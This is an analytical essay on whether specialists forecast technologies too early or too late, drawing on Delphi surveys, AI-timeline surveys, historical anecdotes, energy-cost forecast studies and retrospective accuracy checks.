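The most relevant study of technologists' own forecasts is Gunther Tichy's *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (2002). Tichy, an Austrian economist, used two national Delphi surveys about future technologies, from Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998. According to *The decision Delphi as a tool of technology policy* (2003), panels of experts wrote the Austrian questions, which covered seven fields. The response rate was 46% in the first round and 71% in the second, which left 1,127 responses. Respondents rated their own knowledge, so Tichy could compare the top specialists with people who knew something about a subject but did not consider themselves experts in it.

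The more highly people rated their knowledge, the more optimistic they were. The top specialists were optimistic about whether innovations would be realized, how novel they were and who could lead in exploiting them commercially. Among these specialists, those in business were more optimistic than those in universities or public administration. Tichy attributed the pattern to specialists' involvement in their subjects and to their underestimating how hard it is to put an innovation into practice and get people to use it.

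Two details support this explanation. The specialists' extra optimism was greater for organizational innovations, such as new ways of arranging work, and for the least pioneering ones. These need relatively little new science, so overconfidence about the science can't be the main reason for the extra optimism. They do need managers, workers and customers to change their habits, which a specialist in the invention may know little about. An invention can also work but sell poorly. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined 40 breakthroughs predicted by MIT's magazine *Technology Review* and found that only four had passed $10 billion in sales after 10 to 15 years, though some of the others may have needed longer.

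The difference between business and the universities looks like the effect of money, because it appears among people who rate their knowledge equally highly, but people in business may also know about products that their companies have not announced. Tichy compared experts with other experts, not with what later happened, so the top specialists could have been more optimistic because they were better informed. People who rate themselves as top experts may also be more confident about everything, though Tichy concluded that self-rating was an acceptable way to select experts.

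If the specialists were too optimistic, further rounds of a Delphi survey might not have corrected them. *Der Einfluss der Expertise auf das Antwortverhalten in Delphi-Studien* examined forecasts on more than 1,000 topics from another German survey, Delphi '98. Respondents with more expertise were less willing to move towards the group's average. In most of the 12 fields, the less expert respondents were also more likely to drop out before the second round, which left the specialists with more influence over the final answer. Tichy recommended that organizers recruit people with different levels and kinds of knowledge, not only the leading specialists in each subject.

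### General AI and the rest of AI

Most AI researchers work on particular problems, such as vision or translation. In the 2000s and early 2010s, a small minority pursued artificial general intelligence (AGI) directly and held their own conferences, though the two groups knew much of the same science. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* sorted public predictions made since 2000 by who made them. The median date for human-level AI was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. It was 2101 among people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists, but that group had only six people.

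Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, reports that about 85% of the researchers on general AI were more optimistic than the median AI researcher. The comparison is fragile because it rests on 13 statements from one group and 16 from the other, made over at least 12 years. A colleague of Grace's sorted people into the groups quickly and probably already knew some of the dates they had predicted. All the predictions were public, so selective reporting may have affected the two groups differently.

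A survey from 2012 and 2013 avoids some of these problems. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a machine could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The table gives each group's median answers.

| Group | Replies | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
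| People at conferences on general AI | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

The people at the general AI conferences again gave the earliest date for an even chance, but it was only 10 years before the most-cited authors' date. For a 10% chance, the gap was two years, and the Greek researchers gave an earlier date than both groups. The gap also depends on which average is used. The mean year for an even chance was 2073 in the general AI group and 2072 among the most-cited authors. Means are a poor guide here because respondents could choose any year up to 5000, and a single answer of 5000 would move the mean of 72 people by about 41 years. Still, some people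 in the general AI group must have expected a very long wait.

The philosophy conference result does not fit well with the simple explanation that people choose conferences mainly by when they expect AI. Müller and Bostrom describe the participants as often critical of claims that AI will progress easily, so under that explanation their median estimate should have been far later than the enthusiasts'. It was eight years later, and slightly earlier than that of the most-cited authors. However, half of the people invited did not reply, and the firmest sceptics may have been among them.

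Whatever its cause, the gap affects any headline estimate that combines the groups. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that people from the general AI conferences were the most willing to answer Müller and Bostrom's survey. They made up 42% of respondents, and the overall median date matched theirs, at 2040. Without them, it would have been close to 2050. According to AI Impacts, about 80% of the surveys it had recorded targeted AI researchers of some kind, and around half of those targeted people working on general AI.

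### Why the gap does not prove a bias

Researchers on general AI expected human-level AI one or two decades earlier than their colleagues did, and Grace points out that this gap has at least three plausible explanations. These researchers may have underestimated how long their own project would take. People who already expected human-level AI soon may have been more likely to join them. Or they may have been right, because their work showed them something their colleagues had not yet seen. Any of the three would lead insiders to give earlier dates, so the gap alone doesn't show that they were too optimistic. Grace thinks the second explanation, selection, must account for some of the gap, but doesn't claim to know how much.

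If technologists expect a technology sooner than others do because they know more about it, their dates deserve extra weight, but if they are biased, a reader should assume later dates or rely on someone else's.

Grace concluded that the spread of the predictions couldn't settle the matter. To see why, suppose six ordinary AI researchers expect to wait 10, 20, 30, 50, 70 and 120 years, a median of 40 years.

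- If insiders have the same views but halve every wait, because of the planning fallacy, they will say 5, 10, 15, 25, 35 and 60 years, with a median of 20.
- If only the three most optimistic researchers become insiders, they will say 10, 20 and 30 years, with a median of 20.
- If insiders have learned that the wait will be about 20 years, they might say 15, 20 and 25 years, and the median is again 20.

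In all three cases, the insiders differ from the rest much more among the latest dates than among the earliest. AI Impacts found the same thing in the real predictions, where the gap grew from about five years among the earliest dates to about sixty or more among the latest. There are too few predictions to tell which of the three cases fits best, but the right estimate would be 20 years if the insiders know more, and 40 if they don't (assuming the ordinary researchers are right on average).

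AI Impacts tried using the gap between insiders' and other people's dates, about two decades, as an upper limit on the effect of selection. That limit holds if nothing makes insiders give later dates than other people. If selection caused the whole gap, most of it would be the insiders' error, because removing a few optimists from a large group hardly changes its average. In the earlier example where the most optimistic tenth join a field, the insiders are 35 years too early and everyone else is 4 years too late, which puts the groups 39 years apart.

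The limit is doubtful because insiders may also know about obstacles that outsiders don't, which would make their dates later and hide part of the selection effect. Comparing two groups also can't reveal an error they share. If researchers on general AI and other AI researchers all entered the field because they were hopeful about AI, both medians could be too early, whatever the gap between them.

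### What could separate knowledge from bias

The three explanations do make different predictions about things that researchers could measure.

| Test | Insiders know more | Optimists join | Insiders underestimate their own work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask people on their first day in the field | Little or no gap yet | Gap already there | Little or no gap yet |
| Ask about a rival team's project | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap shrinks or reverses |
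| Show outsiders the insiders' evidence | Outsiders move towards the insiders | Outsiders move little | Outsiders move little |
| Compare many forecasts with outcomes | Insiders are closer | Insiders are too early | Insiders are too early |

The first test would require a survey that follows the same people from before they choose a field until some years afterwards. It would need to include those who leave, because a field could also become more optimistic by losing its sceptics. Engineers whom a company moves onto a new technology without asking them would provide another useful comparison, since they did not choose to work on it.

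Showing outsiders the evidence is easier, but the result is harder to interpret. A confident presentation might persuade them, or their own bias might keep them from changing their minds. Some of what insiders know may also be secret or hard to explain, such as a feel for the work.

Comparing predictions with outcomes is the strongest test of expertise, because it shows whether experts are more accurate or merely have different views from other people. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Werner and Zeidler (2026) asked 127 economists and a representative sample of 6,200 German households to predict the results of an experiment on education policy. The economists were far more accurate about both the average results and the effects of the policy. But they weren't predicting when their own invention would arrive, so the result doesn't show that technologists' knowledge outweighs their biases.

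Comparable evidence on technologies is scarce. In *Expert forecast and realized outcomes in technology foresight*, Apreda, Bonaccorsi and colleagues (2019) observe that it is usually very difficult to compare such forecasts with what happened. A single technology's arrival would not show whether accurate forecasts reflected knowledge or luck. If it comes early, its most optimistic specialists will have given the best dates, even if only hope drew them to the field. Separating knowledge from luck requires forecasts of many technologies, or of many smaller milestones within one field. Forecasts of smaller milestones can be checked sooner, but an engineer who predicts next year's experiments well may still misjudge how many more years of experiments the technology will need.

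## Why might specialists expect a technology too late?

Specialists sometimes give later dates than other forecasters. In a spring 2026 survey, the median AI expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks in 2030, while the median superforecaster expected it in 2028, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. This small gap doesn't show who is right, but hope, money and self-selection can't explain why the specialists' date was later. Other mechanisms may lead specialists to expect a technology too late, and the best-known examples come from nuclear physics and flight.

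### Rutherford and Szilard

In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed hopes of atomic power as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech and started thinking about how to prove him wrong. Nine years later, Enrico Fermi ran the first self-sustaining uranium reactor in Chicago (Wattenberg, 1993, *The Birth of the Nuclear Age*).

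Rutherford had good reasons for his view. Physicists were splitting nuclei by firing protons and alpha particles at them, but nuclei repel these particles because both are positively charged. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* puts the rate of direct hits at about one in a million, even for fast particles. Even if each hit had released a hundred times the energy of the particle that caused it, the experimenter would have got back only a ten-thousandth of the energy spent. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* attributes to Rutherford the objection that accelerating the particles would take far more energy than the nuclei gave out. Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr were also doubtful.

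Szilard thought of using neutrons, which had been discovered in Rutherford's own laboratory the year before. A neutron has no charge, so nuclei don't repel it. If an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could split two more nuclei, which would release four neutrons, and so on. After 80 doublings, more than a trillion trillion nuclei would have split, without anyone having to accelerate particles. Szilard patented the idea in 1934, but the Nuclear Museum notes that scientists still didn't know which elements would work. Chemists in Berlin didn't split uranium until December 1938. Even Fermi once called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an article on the website of a book about AI risk, reports that when his fellow physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said 10%.

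Rutherford may not have been making a forecast. In one version of the remark, he was dismissing people who hoped to use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge", which was correct in 1933. The version Szilard remembered left out that condition. The size of any error also depends on the milestone. The first chain reaction came nine years later, but no reactor produced electricity until 18 years later, and Rutherford was talking about a source of power.

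### Wilbur Wright

In a 1908 speech in Paris, Wilbur Wright admitted he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years (the text is in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*). The brothers flew in 1903.

In the summer of 1901, the Wright brothers tested the largest glider anyone had yet flown. It produced too little lift and kept diving into the ground. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments*, they suspected an error in the tables of Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer. That autumn they built a wind tunnel in Dayton and tested 38 model wings, each at 45 angles. By mid-December, only a few months after Wilbur's gloomy forecast, they had found that the tables were largely right. The main error was in Smeaton's coefficient, a number for calculating the force of moving air, which engineers had trusted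 for almost 150 years.

We don't know exactly what Wilbur Wright predicted. Mississippi State University's *Not within a Thousand Years* quotes his written account, in which he said that people would fly, but not "within our lifetime". Orville remembered the phrase as "not within a thousand years". Wilbur was 34 in 1901, so a lifetime is roughly the same forecast as fifty years, but a thousand years is far longer.

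Even if both stories were accurate, they would be weak evidence about specialists in general, because people repeat them only because the predictions failed. If a hundred experts each say that a different technology is more than fifty years away, and 95 are right, a collection of famous blunders will contain the other five. Luke Muehlhauser, who has written widely on AI forecasting, uses both stories in his essay *Overconfident Pessimism*. One reader asked how he could call people overconfident without counting the pessimistic predictions that came true, and another pointed out that we still have no economical flying cars.

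### What a specialist can miss

Muehlhauser attributes Wilbur's mistake to being "zoomed in" on the difficulty. Wilbur couldn't see how to solve the problem, and he took this as evidence that the solution was far away. People who work on a problem every day know a lot about what has failed, but they can't know about a solution that nobody has found.

Close attention to one's own work also causes the planning fallacy, which makes dates too early. Whether it makes them too early or too late may depend on whether the worker knows what steps remain. A student finishing a thesis can imagine every step but forgets about interruptions, while Wilbur couldn't imagine the step he needed. Muehlhauser quotes a similar distinction by Armstrong and Sotala between "grind", such as finishing a video game, which managers predict fairly well, and "insight", which hardly anyone can predict. If this is right,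 the inside view should produce early dates for grind and some very late ones for insight, though nobody seems to have tested this on a large set of forecasts.

A specialist may also assume that their own route is the only one. Rutherford's arithmetic was right about charged particles but didn't apply to neutrons. If five separate routes to a technology each have a 10% chance of working within twenty years, the chance that at least one works is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), but a specialist who thinks only about their own route will say 10%. The combined chance would be lower if the routes shared an obstacle, such as a material that nobody can make. Chemistry World's *Triggering a nuclear chain reaction* traces Szilard's idea to an exchange between disciplines, which is one way to learn about other routes.

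Specialists may also expect a technology too late because they think linearly. A technology whose sales double every two years will sell 32 times as much after ten years, but someone who expects the increase of the first two years to repeat will predict only six times as much. Linear thinking also affects cost forecasts, because products usually get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. Forecasters can make the opposite mistake if they assume that doubling will continue indefinitely.

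Finally, experts may worry about looking gullible. Ajay Gambhir, a climate researcher at Imperial College London, told Quartz in 2021 that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in cost within ten years, although the cost of solar power had already fallen that fast. A reader of Muehlhauser's essay argued that scientists lose no prestige by wrongly saying that something is decades away, but look like mere enthusiasts if they wrongly say it is coming soon. Start-up founders face the opposite pressure. Fear of looking gullible would affect what experts say more than what they believe, which fits Caviola and Saad's finding that AI experts overestimated how sceptical their colleagues were.

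### "Unpredictable, but not soon"

Muehlhauser noticed that scientists would agree that the future is very hard to predict, then say confidently that a particular technology was more than fifty years away. He argues that these two views are inconsistent. If you know little about when something will happen, your range should be wide enough to include early dates as well as late ones.

If "confidently" means 95% sure, the scientist is giving the technology a 5% chance of arriving in the next fifty years, or about a tenth of a percentage point a year. They would need to know a lot about the obstacles to justify such a low figure, but they have just said that they don't.

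The argument is strong but does not cover every case. Sometimes we know enough to rule out an early date without knowing the actual one. One of Muehlhauser's readers gave the example of travel near the speed of light. Engineers understand every practical form of propulsion, and all of them fall far short. Ignorance can also produce a low probability by itself. Someone who thinks a technology is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next thousand years will give it a 5% chance in the next fifty. But a person who had no idea would struggle to explain why they chose a thousand years instead of a hundred, since a hundred would make the chance 50%. The scientist's confidence has to come from some belief about the technology, which we can ask about.

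Muehlhauser first accused the scientists of overconfidence, but withdrew the charge because he didn't know how their other predictions had turned out. He still thought they were inconsistent. To correct this, he recommends asking why the first answer might be wrong. He quotes research in which people's 80% ranges contained the truth only 30% to 40% of the time. When they estimated the low and high ends in separate stages, the figure rose to nearly 60%. One reader suggested imagining that the technology exists in twenty years and explaining how it came about, but another said such exercises had never given them a new idea.

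### The certainty trough

Specialists may also sound doubtful because they know how shaky the evidence is. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described this pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of nuclear missile guidance systems. The engineers who produced the figures for a missile's accuracy had some doubts about them because they knew how much judgment had gone into them. Officials who used the figures and were committed to the missile programme were much more certain. The greatest doubts came from outsiders who distrusted the programme or favoured a rival weapon, such as the bomber. MacKenzie called this pattern the certainty trough, because on a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the users are at the low point between the engineers and the critics.

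MacKenzie was writing about how well existing missiles worked, so the pattern may not extend to dates. Greater uncertainty should widen a specialist's range of dates without making the median later. It would lead to late dates only if specialists hesitated to support an early date in public, or if their listeners took "I can't say" to mean "not soon".

Aaronson fits this pattern, since he knew far more about quantum computing than Jensen Huang but couldn't say whether Huang's estimate of twenty years was right. But Müller and Bostrom's survey is evidence against it. Among people at conferences on general AI, the median dates for a 10% and a 90% chance of human-level machines were 43 years apart. The gap was 46 years for the most-cited AI authors, 57 for people at the philosophy conference and 73 for members of the Greek AI association. The people closest to building general AI gave the narrowest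 range, although the trough would lead us to expect them to be doubtful. The test is imperfect, because people who expect something soon have less room for a wide range, and none of the four groups closely resembles MacKenzie's officials. Still, it is a reason not to assume that builders are especially uncertain about dates.

### Five percent in twenty years

In *AI Progress Estimate*, Robin Hanson, an economist who worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, asked specialists about past progress instead of asking them for dates. Between 2012 and 2017 he asked about 15 experts how far their own subfield had come in the past twenty years, as a share of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability. He asked them to define the subfield as people had understood it twenty years earlier, since otherwise they might choose areas that had become important because they had gone well.

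Most of the answers were low. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, Murray Shanahan 10% for representing knowledge, Wendy Hall less than 1% for computer-assisted training, and Claire Cardie 20% for language processing. Boi Faltings was an exception, because machines had passed human level in his field, solving problems with many constraints, before the twenty years began.

A field that covers 5% of the distance in 20 years would take 400 years (20 ÷ 0.05) to cover all of it at the same rate, leaving 380 years to go. Mitchell gave her figure in 2012, so it implies a wait of 372 years from 2020. The median in AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) is also 372 years, which would put human-level AI in 2392. Hanson concluded more loosely that it was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries, at current rates of progress. Wilbur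 Wright had reasoned in much the same way when he "considered the progress made and the distance yet to go" after the failures of 1901.

The calculation assumes progress continues at the same speed. If the 5% doubles every ten years instead, the field will reach human level in about 43 years, not 380. Of the nine experts whose views on the pace of progress are known, four said it was speeding up, three said it was steady and two said it was slowing down. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* shows that three of the four who saw acceleration answered in 2015 or 2016. Grace (2015) adds in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* that some experts might have expected steady exponential growth without thinking of it as acceleration.

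Grace also notes that Hanson asked his questions in conversation and got answers that agreed with his own views. His small sample may have included unusually slow subfields. Another objection is that human-level AI may not have to wait for the typical subfield, because a method from one fast-growing area could solve problems in all the others. Asking about subfields as people saw them twenty years ago is a poor way to detect that. And perhaps nobody can say what 5% of the way to human ability means.

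AI Impacts asked a similar question in its 2016 survey of machine learning researchers and extrapolated their answers in the same way. The results depended heavily on how long respondents had worked in their subfield.

| Time in subfield | Respondents | Median wait implied, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 years |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 years |
| 20 years or more (also counted in the row above) | 8 | 142 years |
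| Everyone | 107 | 36 years |

Veterans may have given answers that imply longer waits because they were averaging over slow early years, while newcomers had seen only the recent fast progress. In that case, the newcomers' figure is the better guide, as long as fast progress continues. Two-thirds of respondents said that progress in their subfield was accelerating. But newcomers may also have overestimated the importance of what they had seen.

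For the whole sample, the extrapolation gave 2056, the same year as the median answer to a direct question about how long human-level AI would take. The larger survey therefore didn't reproduce the contradiction in Hanson's poll, where experts' dates had seemed far too early compared with their own accounts of past progress. Hanson's method has also produced some poor dates. For example, Cardie's 20% implies that language processing would reach human level in 2093, which is hard to believe given recent language models.

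### What energy cost

Energy forecasts are better evidence than anecdotes or informal polls, because researchers recorded many experts' predictions in advance and can compare them with actual prices. These are forecasts of cost, but an expert who overestimates what a solar panel will cost in 2019 will usually also expect solar panels to become cheap enough to compete later than they do.

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Jing Meng, Rupert Way, Elena Verdolini and Laura Diaz Anadon made the first systematic comparison of these two kinds of forecast. They took the expert forecasts from elicitations, in which specialists estimate costs and their uncertainty. They generated the others with four statistical models, starting from various past years, and compared both sets with the costs observed in 2019, at most ten years later. The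 six technologies, listed in CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, were nuclear electricity, solar modules, onshore wind, offshore wind, and two types of electrolysis cell, which split water to make hydrogen.

The models projected costs from simple rules, without any engineering detail. Some used Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. At 28% per doubling, for example, a battery that costs $100 will cost $72 after one doubling and about $52 after two. The others used a version of Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, had tested six such rules on past data for 62 technologies and found that Wright's law gave the best forecasts.

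The models' median forecasts were closer than the experts' to the actual 2019 cost for five of the six technologies. Each method also gave a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which should contain the true cost nine times out of ten. The models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' did. But both methods gave median forecasts that were too high for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely reason was a change in the whole energy sector, driven by government policies and by social and market forces. Such a change would have been hard to predict from expertise in solar cells or from past prices.

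The researchers did not claim that models generally forecast costs better than experts. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, stresses that they had few technologies to compare, all from a single period, and that some of the experts' ranges included the true cost.

Wind power experts greatly underestimated how far costs would fall. In a 2015 survey, they gave a low estimate for the cost of onshore wind, which they thought had only a 10% chance of proving too high. The real cost fell by 28% to 36% between 2014 and 2019, further than the median expert had expected even in that low-cost case. The survey had told experts to ignore changes in borrowing costs, but cheaper borrowing explained only a small part of the gap. The experts had also expected turbines to grow more slowly than they did, and may have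 underestimated how much competitive auctions would push down prices. A statistical model would have done no better, because costs fell two to four times as fast with each doubling of capacity as they had in the past. Too much expertise does not seem to have been the problem, since the experts whom the organisers had singled out as leaders in the field tended to be more accurate than the rest about offshore wind. The best forecasts came from people who were more optimistic and gave wider ranges.

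The gap was larger still for solar power. Way and colleagues report in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022) that energy models had projected solar costs to fall by an average of 2.6% a year, but they fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, those rates compound to falls of 23% and 80%. The projections came from people who model whole energy systems, so they are evidence about experts in adjacent fields as much as about technologists.

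*Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts made for electric trucks, which together pointed to battery packs costing around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. The market reached that price in 2024, 26 years earlier. The individual forecasts varied widely, so some experts must have been much closer. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) notes that many projections for solar power and batteries are still too pessimistic.

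But solar panels, wind turbines and batteries are among the great successes of recent technology, and a study of successes will tend to find forecasts that were too cautious. Forecasters have overestimated progress in nuclear energy and in bioenergy with carbon capture. The energy results are much better evidence than Rutherford's "moonshine", but we can't use them to estimate how often specialists expect a technology too late across all technologies, including those that never became cheap.

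Asking specialists for a price may waste some of what they know. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which researchers instead ask them how complex a technology's design is and how much each unit has to be customised. The researchers then use the record of technologies with similar features to estimate how quickly its cost will fall. When they tested this on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs.

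## How accurate have dated technology forecasts been?

Specialists have some reasons to give dates that are too early and others to give dates that are too late. We have to check old forecasts to find out which error is more common. Several researchers have done this, and the success rates they found for the forecasts range from 14% to 76%, partly because they defined a correct forecast very differently.

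### Lists for a fixed year

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight people with scientific backgrounds to grade each item, from "Bingo", for a remarkable prediction that had come true, down to "What?", as in "What were they thinking?" *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% of the items counted as accurate, meaning that their average grade was at least "Okay", the second-highest of five grades.

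The judges gave some of their best grades to forecasts about the business use of computers and home satellite broadcasts, and some of their worst to forecasts about human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than about half in all other fields. Albright suggests that these technologies were easier to forecast because people could already see them getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967.

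Kahn and Wiener were probably far too confident. They wrote that a responsible opinion gave each innovation a great likelihood of arriving before 2000, and that they would agree with about 90% to 95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the 100 to come true. If they gave every item a 90% chance and 45 came true, their Brier score was 0.45 (0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81), much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. They would still have been overconfident under a milder reading he considers, in which "great likelihood" meant something like 65% to 90%.

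This result is about generalists, since Kahn was known for his work on nuclear strategy and the list ranged from lasers to physical fitness. Nobody asked specialists to judge the same 100 items in 1967, so we can't tell whether they would have done better.

Military forecasts seem to have done much better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts for about 2020 from works published between 1991 and 2000. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts in their own fields from 0 for "not true at all" to 1 for "entirely true". A technology earned full marks if any country had a working system that had passed its tests, or if anyone was selling one or using one, even experimentally. The average grade was 0.76.

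Forecasts about information technology (sensing, cyber warfare and command systems) again did better, averaging 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. Kott and Perconti chose not to compare the forecasters with each other, partly because one source was a novel. They describe some of the technologies in the novel, which was written by an Army intelligence officer, as uncannily accurate.

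The list of forecasts made a high score easier because it included predictions that contradicted each other. One author predicted that electromagnetic guns would not be available on ground or air platforms, while another predicted one on an aerial gunship. The list had a similar pair about laser weapons. One forecast in such a pair will usually be right, whatever happens. Kott and Perconti also excluded statements too vague to grade, and nobody knows how those would have scored. The graders worked two years before the forecasts fell due, so they may have missed a few that came true in the remaining time.

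Kott and Perconti also used a more lenient test, counting a forecast as right if it had pointed to a direction of research that was still active and had made significant progress. By that measure, 89% were right. That may be good enough for someone choosing which research to fund, but not for someone who needs the technology by a certain year. In *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, a 2025 paper for NATO, Kott and Perconti put the accuracy of military technology forecasts at 76% or better.

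### Right to within 30%

The lowest success rate comes from *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), which used a stricter rule. It counted a forecast of the year of an event as successful if the error was no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 for 2010 looks 20 years ahead, so the event had to happen within 6 years of 2010.

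The table shows how that forecast would score under three rules. Albright used something close to the second rule, as did Kott and Perconti. Japanese researchers used the third to check their national surveys.

| Technology arrives in | Within 30% | By the predicted date | By the time of a check in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| 2008 | Right | Right | Right |
| 2014 | Right | Wrong | Right |
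| 2018 | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

About 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded under the 30% rule, compared with only 14% of those that looked further ahead. The longer forecasts did worse even though the rule allows them a larger error. A two-year forecast has to be right to within about seven months, and a thirty-year forecast to within nine years.

Fye and colleagues tested nine features of a forecast and found that only the method and how far ahead it looked had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were more accurate than qualitative ones. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but the researchers could not tell why from the data.

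Mullins, who co-wrote the study, later led a larger check of long-term forecasts for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how far it could trust them. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) examined 761 forecasts from 16 reports and established the outcomes of 435. The reports dated from 1964 to 2000 and covered population, the economy, energy and the environment as well as technology. Under the same 30% rule, 37% of the technology forecasts succeeded. Population forecasts did slightly better, at 41%, and economic forecasts did worst, at 18%.

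This time the length of the forecast made little difference. Success rates were 34% for ten years, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer periods. The earlier study had found a rate of 14% beyond ten years, so even researchers from the same firm, using the same rule, got quite different results from different documents. Any general success rate for long forecasts therefore depends heavily on whose forecasts a study checks.

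### Fifty years of Japanese surveys

Japan has asked experts about future technologies roughly every five years since 1971, in Delphi surveys that look about thirty years ahead. The first survey had 644 topics and the fifth, in 1992, had 1,149, each with more than 2,000 responses. In *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, Yokoo (2011) reports that panels of experts judged about 70% of the topics in the first five surveys to have come true fully or partly.

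We can learn little from that figure about how accurate the dates were. The panels asked only whether something had happened by about 2010, so a technology that the 1971 survey predicted for 1980 would count as a success even if it arrived in 2005. Yokoo explains that the panels did not compare the predicted and actual years because it was sometimes hard to say exactly when a technology had arrived.

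The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives a fairer comparison by reporting the state of each survey's topics about twenty years after that survey.

| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
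| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Most of the successes were partial. The panels counted a topic as partly realised if some of it had happened, or if it had happened from some points of view but not others. Without the partly realised topics, the 1992 survey's success rate falls from 68% to 10%.

The share of topics that had fully come true also fell with every survey. Later surveys included more questions about basic science, and the panels that graded them may have had different standards, so the decline does not necessarily mean that the experts got worse. The 1971 share may also be too high, because NISTEP, the government institute that runs the surveys, assessed 530 of that survey's 644 topics and appears to have included those with later dates only if they had already come true.

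Developments that the experts expected early were more likely to happen. A high share of the forecasts in information technology were fully realised, while those in transport and energy did badly. The most common reason for failure was technical difficulty, but some technologies became unnecessary. For example, experts in the 1992 survey predicted that ISDN, an international network of digital telephone lines, would reach almost every country by 2004, but other technologies replaced it first.

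### Dates that moved and dates that didn't

Some of the Japanese forecast dates kept moving later. Experts surveyed in 1971 predicted that a national emergency medical network, which would take patients quickly to the right hospital, would arrive in 1986. Experts asked the same question in 1977 said 1990, and those asked about a slightly more ambitious version in 1982 said 1997. After eleven years, the expected wait was still fifteen years. Japan eventually built most of this system.

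Forecasts about cancer treatment have been less accurate. Experts in the 1992 survey predicted a practical treatment to stop cancers from spreading by 2007. Yokoo notes that experts gave a later date each time they were asked. In the ninth survey, in 2009 and 2010, they expected a drug to exist by 2023 and to reach general clinical use by 2032. The expected wait for practical use had grown from 15 years to more than 20, although the wording of the question had changed. Experts in the 1992 survey also predicted an HIV vaccine by 2003 and the extensive industrial use of room-temperature superconductors by 2008. Neither had happened by the time of the assessment.

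Cloning arrived earlier than forecast, so a reader who had learned from these missed dates to expect delays would have been wrong about it. Just before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, Japanese experts predicted that cloning livestock from ordinary body cells would become possible in 2015, which was at least 18 years too late. Yokoo blames the Delphi method's use of a median, which can hide a few experts who see a breakthrough coming. Some of the error may also have come from not knowing about unpublished work, since Dolly already existed when the experts answered.

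### Were experts worse than other sources?

In Mullins's results, forecasts from expert opinion had the lowest success rate, at 16%, compared with 48% for quantitative trends, 41% for qualitative trends, 38% for computer models and 30% for scenarios. But almost all of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the research institute RAND, while many of the trend forecasts came from the United Nations and covered subjects like the growth of cities. A panel guessing at future inventions had a harder task than a statistician projecting a population, so differences in the questions may explain more of the gap than differences in the forecasters.

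Some of the best results came from technologists. NASA's *Outlook for Space* had a 68% success rate on 28 forecasts, the highest of any report with more than seven forecasts. Mullins classified it under quantitative trends based on its method rather than who wrote it. NASA's other report, on space technology up to 2000, scored 41%. NASA's forecasters knew their field and used data, but they also had an advantage because NASA helped decide which space projects went ahead.

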